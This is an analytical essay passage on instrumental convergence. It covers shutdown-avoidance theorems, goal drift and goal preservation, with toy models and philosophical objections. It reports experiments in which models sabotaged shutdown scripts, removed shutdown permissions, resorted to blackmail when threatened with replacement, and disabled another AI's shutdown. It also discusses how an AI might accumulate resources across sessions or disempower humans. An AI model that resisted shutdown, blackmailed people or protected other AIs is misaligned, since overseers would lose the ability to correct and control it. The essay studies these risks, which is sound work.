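The shutdown theorem also applies only to patient agents, meaning those that care only about their average reward in the very long run. If rewards are independent and an agent looks just one step ahead, going left and going right are equally likely to be best, because the agent ignores what it could do once inside. A patient agent need not have a lasting goal, since it may care deeply about the distant future today and about something else tomorrow.

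Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, because real agents rarely find the best policy and often see only part of their surroundings. They also suggest, but don't prove, that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### A choice between shutdown and a hub

A smaller example, which comes from none of these papers, shows what happens when the goal can change. An agent can shut down or go to a hub, where it will choose one of three further outcomes. We draw the agent's values for shutdown and for each of the three outcomes independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

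If the goal lasts, the agent would pick its favourite of the three outcomes at the hub. It therefore shuts down only if it values shutdown more than all three. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest value, so the agent goes to the hub with probability 3/4.

Now suppose the agent foresees that it will have a new, unrelated goal when it chooses at the hub. Judged by its present goal, that choice will be random, so the hub is worth only the average of the three values. This average is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it, so the probability of going to the hub drops to 1/2. If the agent doesn't foresee the change, the probability stays at 3/4. The last column of the table gives the average value of the final outcome, judged by the agent's original goal.

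| What happens to the goal at the hub | Chance that the agent goes to the hub | Average value by its first goal |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts | 75% | 0.80 |
| It changes, and the agent foresees this | 50% | 0.64 |
| It changes, and the agent does not foresee this | 75% | 0.60 |

The agent's first choice therefore depends on whether it expects its goal to last, not on whether the goal does last. Someone who saw only that choice could not tell an agent with a permanent goal from one that wrongly expects its goal to last.

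Adding more outcomes beyond the hub does not by itself make an agent more likely to go there. With 99 of them, an agent with a lasting goal goes to the hub 99 per cent of the time, but an agent that expects to have an unrelated goal later still goes only half the time. The extra options are useful to an agent if something will later choose among them by the agent's present standards.

In practice a goal might survive only some of the time. If the agent thinks it will keep its goal with probability $q$, and otherwise get an unrelated one, it values the hub at $q$ times the best of the three values plus $1-q$ times their average. It then goes to the hub with probability

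$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{q}{4}.$$

If an agent has an even chance of keeping its goal, the probability that it avoids shutdown is 62.5 per cent. The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore weakens steadily as the agent becomes less likely to keep its goal, but it does not require any particular amount of persistence.

An agent already at the hub gets 0.75 on average if it chooses by its present goal, and 0.5 if it chooses by an unrelated one. Keeping its goal there gains it 0.25 on average, so an agent that foresees a change of goal has a reason to prevent it.

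The hub offers choices but no resources, and resources may be useful for almost any goal. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AIs to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need to refuel. A driver whose destination changes can still use the fuel. But a driver who foresees the change and cares only about the old destination has no reason to pay for a full tank, even if they will want one after the change.

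### Gallow's three tendencies

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds weaker effects than Turner and colleagues do. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires give a number to each "world", a possible way for everything to go. A world includes Sia's own actions, so she can care about how she reaches a result as well as about the result. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting the calculation to conquer humanity.

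Gallow draws Sia's desires at random, subject to three conditions. First, we don't expect her to like any world more than any other. Second, the value she assigns to each world is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it. Third, we can't infer anything about how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others.

It follows that for any two courses of action, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This doesn't make every action equally likely to be her favourite when she has more than two to choose from, and Gallow finds three tendencies:

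- She tends to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- She tends to choose acts that allow her more choices later.
- She tends to keep her present desires, at least in many simple decisions.

Gallow finds support for only one of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, preserving one's desires. He finds no general tendency to pursue survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. For example, if an agent's only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the delivery.

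The tendency to leave less to chance comes from averaging. An act that could lead to many worlds has an expected value close to the middle, because worlds the agent loves and worlds she hates cancel out. An act that leads to a single world is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, she chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He adds that technology and cognitive enhancement may well make the future harder to predict, in which case this tendency would make her less likely to choose them.

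Gallow uses a game to show why Sia favours having later choices. Each day she can take a prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. On the first day she compares one prize with the best of all the others, so she will probably wait. The hub works in the same way when the goal lasts. But wanting later choices is different from wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can stop and live, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she survives. Most possible plans involve playing at least once, so she will probably play, although each round has a one in six chance of killing her.

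Gallow's example of desire preservation allows the goal to change. Sia can keep her desires and later choose whichever of $a$ and $b$ she now prefers, or adopt new desires that will make her choose $a$. Gallow lets her care about the change itself, so getting $a$ after a change is a separate outcome with its own value. She keeps her desires if that value is lower than the value of the better of the other two outcomes, which happens two times in three when all the values have the same distribution. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the more general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals because doing so helps them achieve those goals.

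Sia's preference for having later choices depends on how Sia expects to make them. Gallow distinguishes a "sophisticated" agent, which predicts what its future self will want, from a "resolute" one, which picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent that foresees having an unrelated goal at the hub goes there only half the time. A resolute agent would still go three-quarters of the time if its commitment survived the change of goal, because it would keep following its old plan.

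### How the draw affects the result

A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper objected that none of its models included actions like gathering resources or improving technology. The commenter proposed one in which an agent makes small changes to the world over a million steps, and can improve its technology early on so that its later changes have more effect. The commenter expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that two tendencies oppose each other in such a case. Seeking power may open up more plans, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he had no idea which tendency would be stronger.

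The commenter answered that Gallow was comparing the wrong things. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Sia may be equally likely to prefer either plan, but the commenter wanted to know how many of the best plans begin by improving technology, and argued that nearly all of them could. The commenter also removed chance from the proposed world and let every first step allow the same number of later actions, so that neither of Gallow's tendencies applies. Better technology, the commenter maintained, would still help.

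That depends on how we draw the desires. If Sia's liking for each complete sequence of actions is independent of her liking for every other, then each sequence in the commenter's revised world is equally likely to be her favourite, and improving technology gets no advantage from being the first step. It gets one only if similar outcomes have similar values.

In another made-up example, an agent has ten moves to bring a dial, now at 0, as close as possible to a target that we draw uniformly at random from between −100 and 100. Each move can shift the dial by up to 1. If the agent spends its first move on an upgrade, each of the other nine can shift the dial by up to 10. Without the upgrade, the agent can't move the dial beyond 10 in either direction, so upgrading is better for the 90 per cent of targets that are farther away. Better technology now helps with most goals because the agent cares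 about where the dial ends up, not about each sequence of moves separately.

The upgrade stops being useful if the agent knows that a new, unrelated target will guide its last nine moves. The upgrade would then only make the agent better at moving the dial away from the old target in pursuit of the new one. Whatever its present target, the agent should expect the dial to end up farther from it after an upgrade than after the best ordinary first move. Gallow's independence assumption therefore hides an important kind of convergence, but this convergence also depends on the agent expecting its goal to last.

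Other commenters objected that similar worlds should have similar values. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural way he could find to assign probabilities to desires, and asked what the right way would be. Turner and colleagues also made a choice by giving every shuffled reward function the same weight, so they face a similar question.

### Thorstad's ladder

The remark about not robbing a bank belongs to a distinction that Thorstad draws between three claims, each stronger than the last:

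- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would make agents with a wide range of goals more likely to achieve them.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Goal Realization requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. We can't say whether reaching the hub in the example promotes the agent's present goal until we know which goal the agent will have when it next chooses.

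Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people told him that a superintelligence could get power with far fewer drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the agent wants. His answer is fair if we know nothing about the agent's desires. But if we expect an AI to care mainly about distant results, as the agent with the dial does, greater ability can reduce the drawbacks of getting power.

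The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on how much power an agent wants. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His first objection, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown explains why we might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower us, but not why it would try. An agent might want to stay switched on so that it can drink green tea or save the whales. Keeping its options open also doesn't have to mean removing humans, since, as Gallow points out, a world with fewer other agents may offer it fewer choices.

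This objection refutes the claim that the theorems prove a catastrophe is likely. Turner and colleagues made the more limited point that designers might not be able to switch off an agent that had begun to misbehave. That matters even if few agents want to take over, because shutdown is one way to deal with those that do. It also matters when an agent's goal looks harmless, since an agent that wants to save whales might resist people who try to correct its mistaken idea of how to save them.

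### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad's second objection is that the danger might be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. We would then only need to teach AIs about Dreamland. If we reply that a clever agent would see all these states as much the same, we give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

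The hub calculation supports him. If shutdown is replaced with ten dream states, each given an independent value, an agent with a lasting goal goes to the hub only when one of the three outcomes there is the best of the thirteen, which happens about 23 per cent of the time. If the agent values all ten dream states equally, the figure returns to 75 per cent. A defender of the theorems therefore has to say which differences between outcomes an AI would care about, and can't derive this from the theorems themselves.

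Dreamland is less convincing as a practical remedy. It is safe in the model because nothing outside can disturb it, but a real machine that counts sheep needs electricity, and people could unplug it. If the machine wanted to keep counting for as long as possible, it might have a reason to stop them.

Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. Most ways of shuffling these values produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but the original agent acts on its actual values, which favour shutdown. He compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, many more shuffled versions of his values favour a crime. That doesn't mean he was ever at much risk of becoming a criminal, because he got his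 values from his upbringing, not from shuffling. He expects that even an imperfectly trained superintelligence could likewise learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we know something about which rewards are likely. They reply that a reward function without dangerous incentives may still be hard to find, which is the difficulty that Marklund and colleagues tried to measure. Thorstad's comparison also assumes that an AI's training resembles a decent upbringing. He gives a good reason not to treat every shuffled goal as equally likely, but this doesn't show that the goals training produces will be safe.

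The last commenter on Gallow's draft argued similarly that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to use the probabilities that actual training would produce. Gallow also calls for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything at all. That work would have to find out how long their goals last and whether the systems expect them to last. With three outcomes at the hub, expecting its goals to last is enough alone to raise a system's chance of avoiding shutdown from 50 to 75 per cent.

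## An assistant given a new goal in every session

In ordinary use, an AI assistant's goals seem to last about as long as a conversation. An assistant that helps one user fix a program doesn't keep trying to fix it while writing a poem for the next user. If an assistant resists being switched off, it may be protecting its current task, or it may want to survive in every conversation. A 2025 experiment was designed to tell these explanations apart, and readers of the results then argued about whether the difference matters.

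### Why the models resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, sometimes even when Palisade had warned it about the shutdown in its instructions and told it to comply. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often.

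*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar test that the team built and ran on Gemini. The model had to run a command to get each problem, then submit its answers after the last one. The third time it ran the command, it received a problem and a warning that running the command again would shut it down. If it followed its instructions and ran the command again, it could never submit its answers. The team ran each version of the test about 1,000 times.

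| Instructions | When the shutdown came | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problems | During the task | 7% |
| The same, plus an advance warning and an order to comply | During the task | 84% |
| The same, plus a statement that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | During the task | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | During the task | 100% |
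| The original instructions, without the clarification | After the task | 100% |

The team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command again. A model that first saved its answers counted as resisting, so the 7 per cent figure overstates Gemini's resistance. But in some runs that included the advance warning, Gemini tried to remove the permission that let the shutdown script run, which is harder to excuse.

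Gemini writes out its reasoning before it acts. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its task, or at least not lose its work. In 89 per cent of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. It resisted without mentioning this suspicion in only about 18 of every 1,000 runs, although the suspicion may not have caused the resistance in the other cases. One of the researchers later compared the model to a player in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game and assumes the announcement is part of the puzzle. A reader still found the behaviour strange, because people who have agreed to give up their pen if asked during a quiz do not usually hide it.

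The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. The strongest evidence is in the last two rows of the table. Gemini allowed the shutdown once it had finished its work, and telling it that it would be wiped made no difference. The clarified instructions stopped all resistance from o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, in about 500 runs each.

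The 100 per cent figures do not rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted in 0.3 per cent of cases would still show no resistance in a thousand runs about one time in twenty. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and the Google DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording also worked less well in the team's own environment. The team warned that resistance might return in a modified version of the test.

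The models protected a set of maths answers that mattered to them, if at all, for only a single session. That temporary goal was enough to make them interfere with their own shutdown.

### Finding the same means again each time

In the discussion beneath *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a critic argued that the study had missed why shutdown avoidance is interesting. The critic worried that AI systems will increasingly notice that things we don't want them to do are useful for their goals. Avoiding shutdown is one example. An explicit instruction can suppress it, but the same instruction wouldn't stop an AI from, say, reporting its user to the government. The critic thought the models understood that avoiding shutdown would help them, but that they currently care more about following instructions.

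One of the study's authors replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its task. In the general kind, training has made the model preserve itself whenever it has the choice, whatever its task. The author thought the narrow kind and ordinary obedience explained all the results. A model that adopts whatever goal its prompt contains is "a powerful and dangerous tool", while one that keeps its own goal across contexts is a dangerous agent.

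The critic did not think avoiding shutdown in general was any different from avoiding it during one task. A model that infers during one task that avoiding shutdown would help can infer it again during the next. It only has to think harder to behave this way more widely. Even if each session began with a different utility function, nearly all of those functions would favour gaining power and staying in operation. The critic saw "no need for continuity in goals, or self-identity or anything like that".

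The author considered this the crux of their disagreement. If people can set an AI's goal in each session, they can also set limits that override it. They could begin a prompt by telling the model never to do anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood its intentions and the consequences, then describe the user's task. The author thinks much of the difficulty of alignment comes from not knowing how to give an AI specific goals and limits at all. If plain language works, that difficulty shrinks, and more capable models should understand the language better.

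The critic's argument doesn't depend on goal preservation, so the objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* doesn't affect it. An assistant that gets a new goal every morning can drop the previous day's goal and still spend each day gathering whatever helps with the current one.

### What each side has to assume

The critic is right only if the goals people actually give an AI make power useful. In the shutdown-or-hub example, a random goal that lasted until the end of the session would usually do so, but people don't choose tasks at random. An assistant translating a letter gains nothing from more computers or an extra year of operation. The critic's argument is more convincing for long and difficult tasks, because developers want AI systems that do well at these, and a system that never took useful intermediate steps would do badly. Still, renaming a script to save some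 maths answers is far less extreme than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad's question of why an AI would go that far applies to a goal that lasts one session as much as to a permanent one.

The proposal requires somebody to write the limit into every session, and the model to understand it and apply it in situations nobody foresaw. The model must also rank obeying the limit above the task in every session, so the proposal relies on one priority staying the same across contexts even though the tasks change. It also does little about people who would rather leave the limit out.

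Some evidence suggests that general limits are weaker than specific ones. Another commenter asked whether telling the model its real goal was to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. A defender of the study said no, because the model didn't know what the user intended. Sometimes it decided that the user wanted it to find and disable the shutdown script. A more capable model might guess better, as the author expects. But the limit about what creators would disapprove of requires the same kind of guess, which is hardest in unusual situations, where the limit matters most.

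A commenter in the same discussion quoted a harsher test by Anthropic. In an invented scenario, models learned that a company planned to replace them and that one of its executives was having an affair. Most of the models resorted to blackmail even when they had no assigned goal and were told that the replacement shared their priorities. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the description of the new model. Anthropic could not say how much of this came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, the blackmail continued when Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to the prompts.

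Newer results are mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work by a Google DeepMind team, which found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of their goals, and said that businesses rarely use such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz got very different behaviour from prompts that, according to one of them, did not stress goals either. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials in which the two had a history of friendly interactions. Devotion to an assigned task does not obviously explain this.

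These experiments support the author's view for current models in simple settings, where a clear sentence about priorities can stop the behaviour. They don't show that a single sentence written in advance would cover all the other means an AI might find useful.

### The argument that goals drift

Defenders of the third position reject an earlier step in the critic's reasoning. They hold that convergence arguments fail if goals can change. One of their examples is a paperclip maximiser that earns a fortune to spend on paperclips, then has a kind of existential crisis and wants to destroy itself.

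This is too strong as a general claim because it ignores when the goals change. An instrumental argument needs a goal to last only as long as the plan it explains. If an assistant gets a new goal each morning and its plans take an afternoon, its goal stays constant throughout each plan. The suicidal paperclip maximiser example works because its goal changes in the middle of a plan.

The same writers give a reason to expect such changes in the middle of a catastrophic plan in particular. Suppose developers train an agent to go from room A through rooms B and C to room D. One agent might want to reach D from the start. Another might want B when it is in A, C when it is in B, and D when it is in C. Both take the same route, so training rewards them equally and gives no reason to expect the first kind. In a room that neither has seen, the first may still look for D, but nobody knows what the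 second will want.

An AI that transformed the world would keep encountering situations unlike any in its training, such as a world in which factories cover the continents and governments have disappeared. The further its plan advanced, the less familiar its surroundings would become, and the more likely it would be to change its goals or lose interest. Defenders of this view think the AI's long-run effect might even be close to zero. Unlike Yudkowsky, who thinks human extinction is easy to predict, they think it is hard to predict, but they don't conclude that AI is safe.

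The argument gives a reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would spend a billion years turning galaxies into paperclips, but a much weaker reason to expect that humans would survive the AI's early actions. Taking power from humans would mostly involve familiar activities, such as writing software, earning money and persuading people. The AI would encounter the strangest surroundings later, when it might already be too late for us. The near-zero estimate also requires harmful actions to cancel out, and they don't. An AI that builds a factory can demolish it and leave things roughly as they were, but a deadly virus can keep spreading after the AI that released it loses interest.

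### A plan that takes 500 steps

Whether an intermediate goal can survive a series of changes depends on how often they happen and how much the new goals have in common with the old ones. Suppose a plan takes 500 steps, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that a new goal replaces the agent's current one. The original goal lasts to the end with probability

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

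or about 0.7 per cent. A forecast that relied on the agent wanting the same thing throughout would therefore almost always fail.

Now suppose that the plan gathers resources, and that 90 per cent of the possible new goals also favour gathering them. At each step, the chance that the agent gets a goal which doesn't favour this is only a tenth of 1 per cent. Pursuit of the resources continues without interruption to the end with probability

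$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.1)^{500} = 0.999^{500} \approx 0.61.$$

The goal changes five times on average, but the agent is more likely than not to behave at every step as if it had one lasting goal.

This result supports the critic, but it depends heavily on the 90 per cent, which is Arbital's arbitrary threshold. If only half of the new goals favoured gathering resources, the 61 per cent would fall to 8 per cent. If 99 per cent did, it would rise to 95 per cent. The calculation also assumes that each new goal is independent of the others and of how far the plan has progressed, that the agent can continue the plan from where it stands, and that foreseeing the changes of goal doesn't alter how it acts.

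People who expect goals to drift would object most to the assumption that goals change at a constant rate. The rate might instead be 1 per cent per step in the first half of the plan and 10 per cent in the second half, when the agent's surroundings are stranger. The agent would then pursue the plan without interruption in only about 6 per cent of runs, even though 90 per cent of new goals would still give it reason to continue. So convergence doesn't defeat the drift argument if goals change quickly enough. But the agent would still get through the first half in 78 per cent of runs, and whether that is enough for a catastrophe depends on how much damage it can do before its surroundings become strange.

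### Whether later goals keep the earlier gains

An interruption may not end the danger. Suppose the agent gathers one unit of resources at each step while its goal favours doing so, and the rate of change is again 1 per cent throughout. When it gets a goal that doesn't favour gathering, it might abandon the project for good but leave the stock alone, ignore the stock until another change of goal makes it useful again, or destroy everything, so that it has to start from nothing under a later goal.

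| Effect of a goal that doesn't favour gathering | Average stock after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Gathering stops for good, and the stock remains | 393 |
| Gathering pauses until a suitable goal returns | 460 |
| The agent destroys the stock, and gathering starts again when a suitable goal returns | 361 |

Even in the destructive case, the average stock is large because most goals are suitable. But individual runs differ widely. A plan that needs all 500 units by the last step succeeds 61 per cent of the time in each of the three cases. A plan that needs only 300 can often succeed despite a pause, but not after a late act of destruction.

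What one session of a real assistant can pass on to the next depends on how people have set the assistant up. A chatbot that starts every conversation with no memory, no money and no access to earlier files inherits nothing. A thousand such sessions might all seek the same resources, but each would have to start from scratch. An assistant with a bank account and permanent files can inherit the money, passwords and software that earlier sessions acquired, and these can be useful even if its next goal is unrelated to the last one.

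The later session might also not use these things. An assistant asked for a poem has little use for a hundred stolen passwords, and a well-behaved one that found them might warn its user. The critic's case is therefore weakest when most sessions are short and harmless, because each gives someone a chance to notice what an earlier session did. It is stronger when a company gives one system a series of demanding projects and lets it keep what it gains from each.

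The proposed remedy of setting a limit in every session works only as long as humans write the prompts. If an assistant can start other sessions and write their instructions, or leave notes that later sessions treat as instructions, those sessions can inherit its goal even though nothing inside the model preserves it. The first assistant would need no reason to pass on the goal beyond wanting help with its own task.

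### One long session

No goal has to carry over between sessions if a single session is long enough for the whole plan. Suppose people divide the same 500-step plan into ten sessions of 50 steps. The first session's goal favours gathering resources, and each later session gets a new goal with a 90 per cent chance of favouring it. The assistant then keeps gathering resources through all ten sessions about 39 per cent of the time. In one 500-step session with a constant goal, no change of goal can interrupt the gathering.

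How long a session lasts matters less than what the agent can do before it ends. A fast system with many copies might do in a day what would take a person years. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were working on an evaluation, not on a goal they had kept for years. A commenter on the shutdown study imagined a future model put in charge of a paperclip factory and told to produce more. Its goal comes entirely from its instructions and might be gone the next day, but during the job it has the same reasons to avoid interference as a permanent paperclip maximiser with the same deadline.

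A bounded job would be safer. An order for 10,000 paperclips by Friday gives the model much less to gain from taking over other factories than an order for as many as possible by the end of the decade. The study makes a similar distinction and treats long-term goals without bounds as far more worrying than goals that a sentence in the prompt can limit. But limits have more time to fail in a long session. If an agent's wants drift as its surroundings become less familiar, its willingness to obey an instruction from the start of the session may drift too.

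## An agent that knows its goals will change

An agent whose goals change may notice this. If it expects to want something else tomorrow, and to be able to undo today's work, it has a reason to act before its goals change. Many theorists therefore expect capable agents to stop their goals from changing, either by protecting the present goal or by settling on a compromise between their goals. An agent with a context-dependent objective could thus turn itself into the classic agent with a fixed objective.

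### Alice and the werewolf

One example in this debate is Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. As a human she keeps turning a switch on, and as a werewolf she keeps turning it off, so both forms waste their effort.

Suppose Alice runs a sheep farm and spends half the year as a human and half as a werewolf. The human wants the gate shut, which is worth 80 points to her for a full year, and the yard lamps lit, which is worth 20. The werewolf wants the lamps dark, which is worth 80 points to her for a full year, and the gate open, which is worth 20. Part of a year counts in proportion.

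Each form cares about the gate and the lamps all year, including the months when the other form is in control. So Alice is like the drinker whose wishes for every future occasion change between morning and night. If each form cared only about its own months, the two would have no reason to fight.

When Alice becomes human, she shuts the gate and lights the lamps. When she becomes a werewolf, she opens the gate and puts the lamps out. Each form gets everything it wants for half the year, which is worth 50 points, but loses perhaps 10 points undoing the other's changes, leaving it with 40. If the human then buys a stronger lock and the werewolf buys a crowbar, the gate is still open for half the year, and both are worse off by what they spent.

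Both forms would do better if the gate stayed shut and the lamps stayed dark all year, because each would then get what it cares about most.

| Arrangement | Human's points | Werewolf's points |
|---|---|---|
| Each form changes everything back | 40 | 40 |
| Gate always shut, lamps always dark | 80 | 80 |
| The human chains up the werewolf | 95 | 0 |
| The werewolf chains up the human | 0 | 95 |

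Each form gains 40 points from the deal, 10 because the deal saves work and 30 because the forms have different priorities. If both forms cared equally about the gate and the lamps, the same deal would give each of them a total of only 50 points.

A promise may not be enough to secure the deal. In her human months, Alice could keep the gate shut but still light the lamps, which would bring her 10 more points for perhaps 5 points of work. The werewolf can foresee this, so it has little reason to leave the gate alone. The two forms can solve this problem by replacing both utility functions with their sum, which Alice would keep in either form. Under the sum, a shut gate is worth 80 and an open one 20, while dark lamps are worth 80 and lit ones 20. Alice would then want the gate shut and the lamps dark in both forms, so neither form would be tempted to cheat.

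In the online discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one contributor suggests similarly treating a person with inconsistent preferences as several agents whose preferences we combine. The contributor cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so Alice's two forms would have to bargain over them.

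They may not bargain at all if one of them can win outright. The human loses 5 points by chaining up the werewolf, but afterwards she has everything as she likes it. Suppose the werewolf chains her up instead if she tries and fails. She should then prefer the deal unless her chance of success is above 84 per cent. If no binding deal is available, she should try if her chance is above 42 per cent.

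Even a form that has already lost can offer a deal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that a defeated military system would rather accept a change that keeps some of its goals than be destroyed. A chained werewolf could agree to new goals under which the gate stays shut and the lamps are dark on only one night in five. The human would get 96 points, because she would no longer lose points for using the chains, and the werewolf would get 16 instead of nothing.

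### Judging the future by present goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for goal preservation in *The basic AI drives* (2008). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or an arsonist's suggestion, makes it want to burn them. The agent would then be doing harm by its original standards. He concludes that an agent able to modify itself will want to make its goals explicit and protect them, since one mistake could spoil everything it does afterwards. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, a chess robot objects to learning checkers, even though the addition is harmless, because it would then play less chess.

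Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, and an agent in a conflict might come to value revenge so that others believe its threats.

His argument requires the agent to judge the future by the goals it has now. Let $V_0(s)$ be the value that an agent gives to a state of the world $s$ today, and $V_t(s)$ the value it will give to that state at time $t$. If $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, the agent could maximise either of these sums:

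$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right].$$

An agent that uses $V_0$ throughout has a reason to keep its goal. A commenter in a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* points out that an agent that uses $V_t$ would gladly swap its goal for an easier one. If human-Alice reasoned this way, she would take a pill that made both her forms content with any gate and any lamps, and she would not mind what happened to the sheep.

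In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button, but she doesn't press it. On the first day she paints, as her goal requires. On the second day she stops, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue anything she wants. They argue that she is never instrumentally irrational.

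A critic replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. This seems right if she wants the wall to be blue on the second day, however she has changed by then, but it would be wrong if she wanted only to succeed at whatever goal she happened to have. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it, and says that the paper doesn't predict what agents will do. The paper therefore doesn't remove human-Alice's motive, as long as she cares what happens to the gate while she is a werewolf. The agent at the hub cared about its future in this way, and keeping its goal there was worth 0.25 on average.

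### Paying to go round in circles

An agent with changing goals has a further reason to stop them from changing if other agents can profit from each change. Omohundro starts with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. From Chicago, the traveller drives to New York, then to Memphis and then back to Chicago, burning fuel only to end up in the same place. This traveller's preferences conflict at a single moment, but an agent whose preferences are consistent at every moment can suffer the same loss if they change over time.

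Suppose the factory machine, which wants paperclips when its lamp is green and staples when it is red, also wants money under either light. It starts under the green light with a case of paperclips. The lamp changes color once a day, and a trader is always willing to swap one product for the other and charges a dollar per swap.

1. The lamp turns red. The machine now prefers staples, so it pays a dollar and hands over the paperclips.
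2. The lamp turns green. The machine pays another dollar to get the paperclips back.
3. The trader returns every day. After ten changes of colour the machine has its original case of paperclips and ten dollars less.

Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. Every swap was an improvement by the machine's standards at the time. The machine counts as having lost ten dollars for nothing only because it wants money under both lights, so the pump relies on one desire that doesn't change.

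If the machine foresees all this on the first morning, it can avoid most of the loss. Suppose a locksmith offers to seal the warehouse for ten days for three dollars. Under the green light, the machine would rather keep its paperclips and lose three dollars than end up with the same paperclips and lose ten, so it buys the lock. If the locksmith had come while the lamp was red and the warehouse held staples, the machine would have sealed in the staples. The machine has a reason to lock in its current preference under either light, but that preference depends on which light is on.

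The machine could also protect itself with a rule against paying to reverse an earlier swap. This would limit its loss to one dollar, although the lamp would keep changing what it wants. The money pump therefore gives the machine a reason to stop wasting money, but not a reason to want the same product forever.

Omohundro expects the pressure to go further in a self-improving AI. Competitors and natural selection act only against weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. An AI that inspects its own design could look for every possible weakness and remove each one it can fix without using too many resources. He thinks such an AI would eventually become an agent that maximises expected utility.

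### Shah's objection

These are called coherence arguments. They conclude that an agent should act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, since otherwise it will sometimes give up resources and gain nothing by its own standards. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that we can't predict how an agent will behave from this conclusion, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The rewriting that gave the factory machine one fixed objective would also give one to a robot that lies on the floor twitching.

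*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's objection to coherence arguments. All behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour isn't directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The comment calls this technically sound but incomplete. Shah himself thinks developers will probably build goal-directed agents, and denies only that the coherence theorems prove they will.

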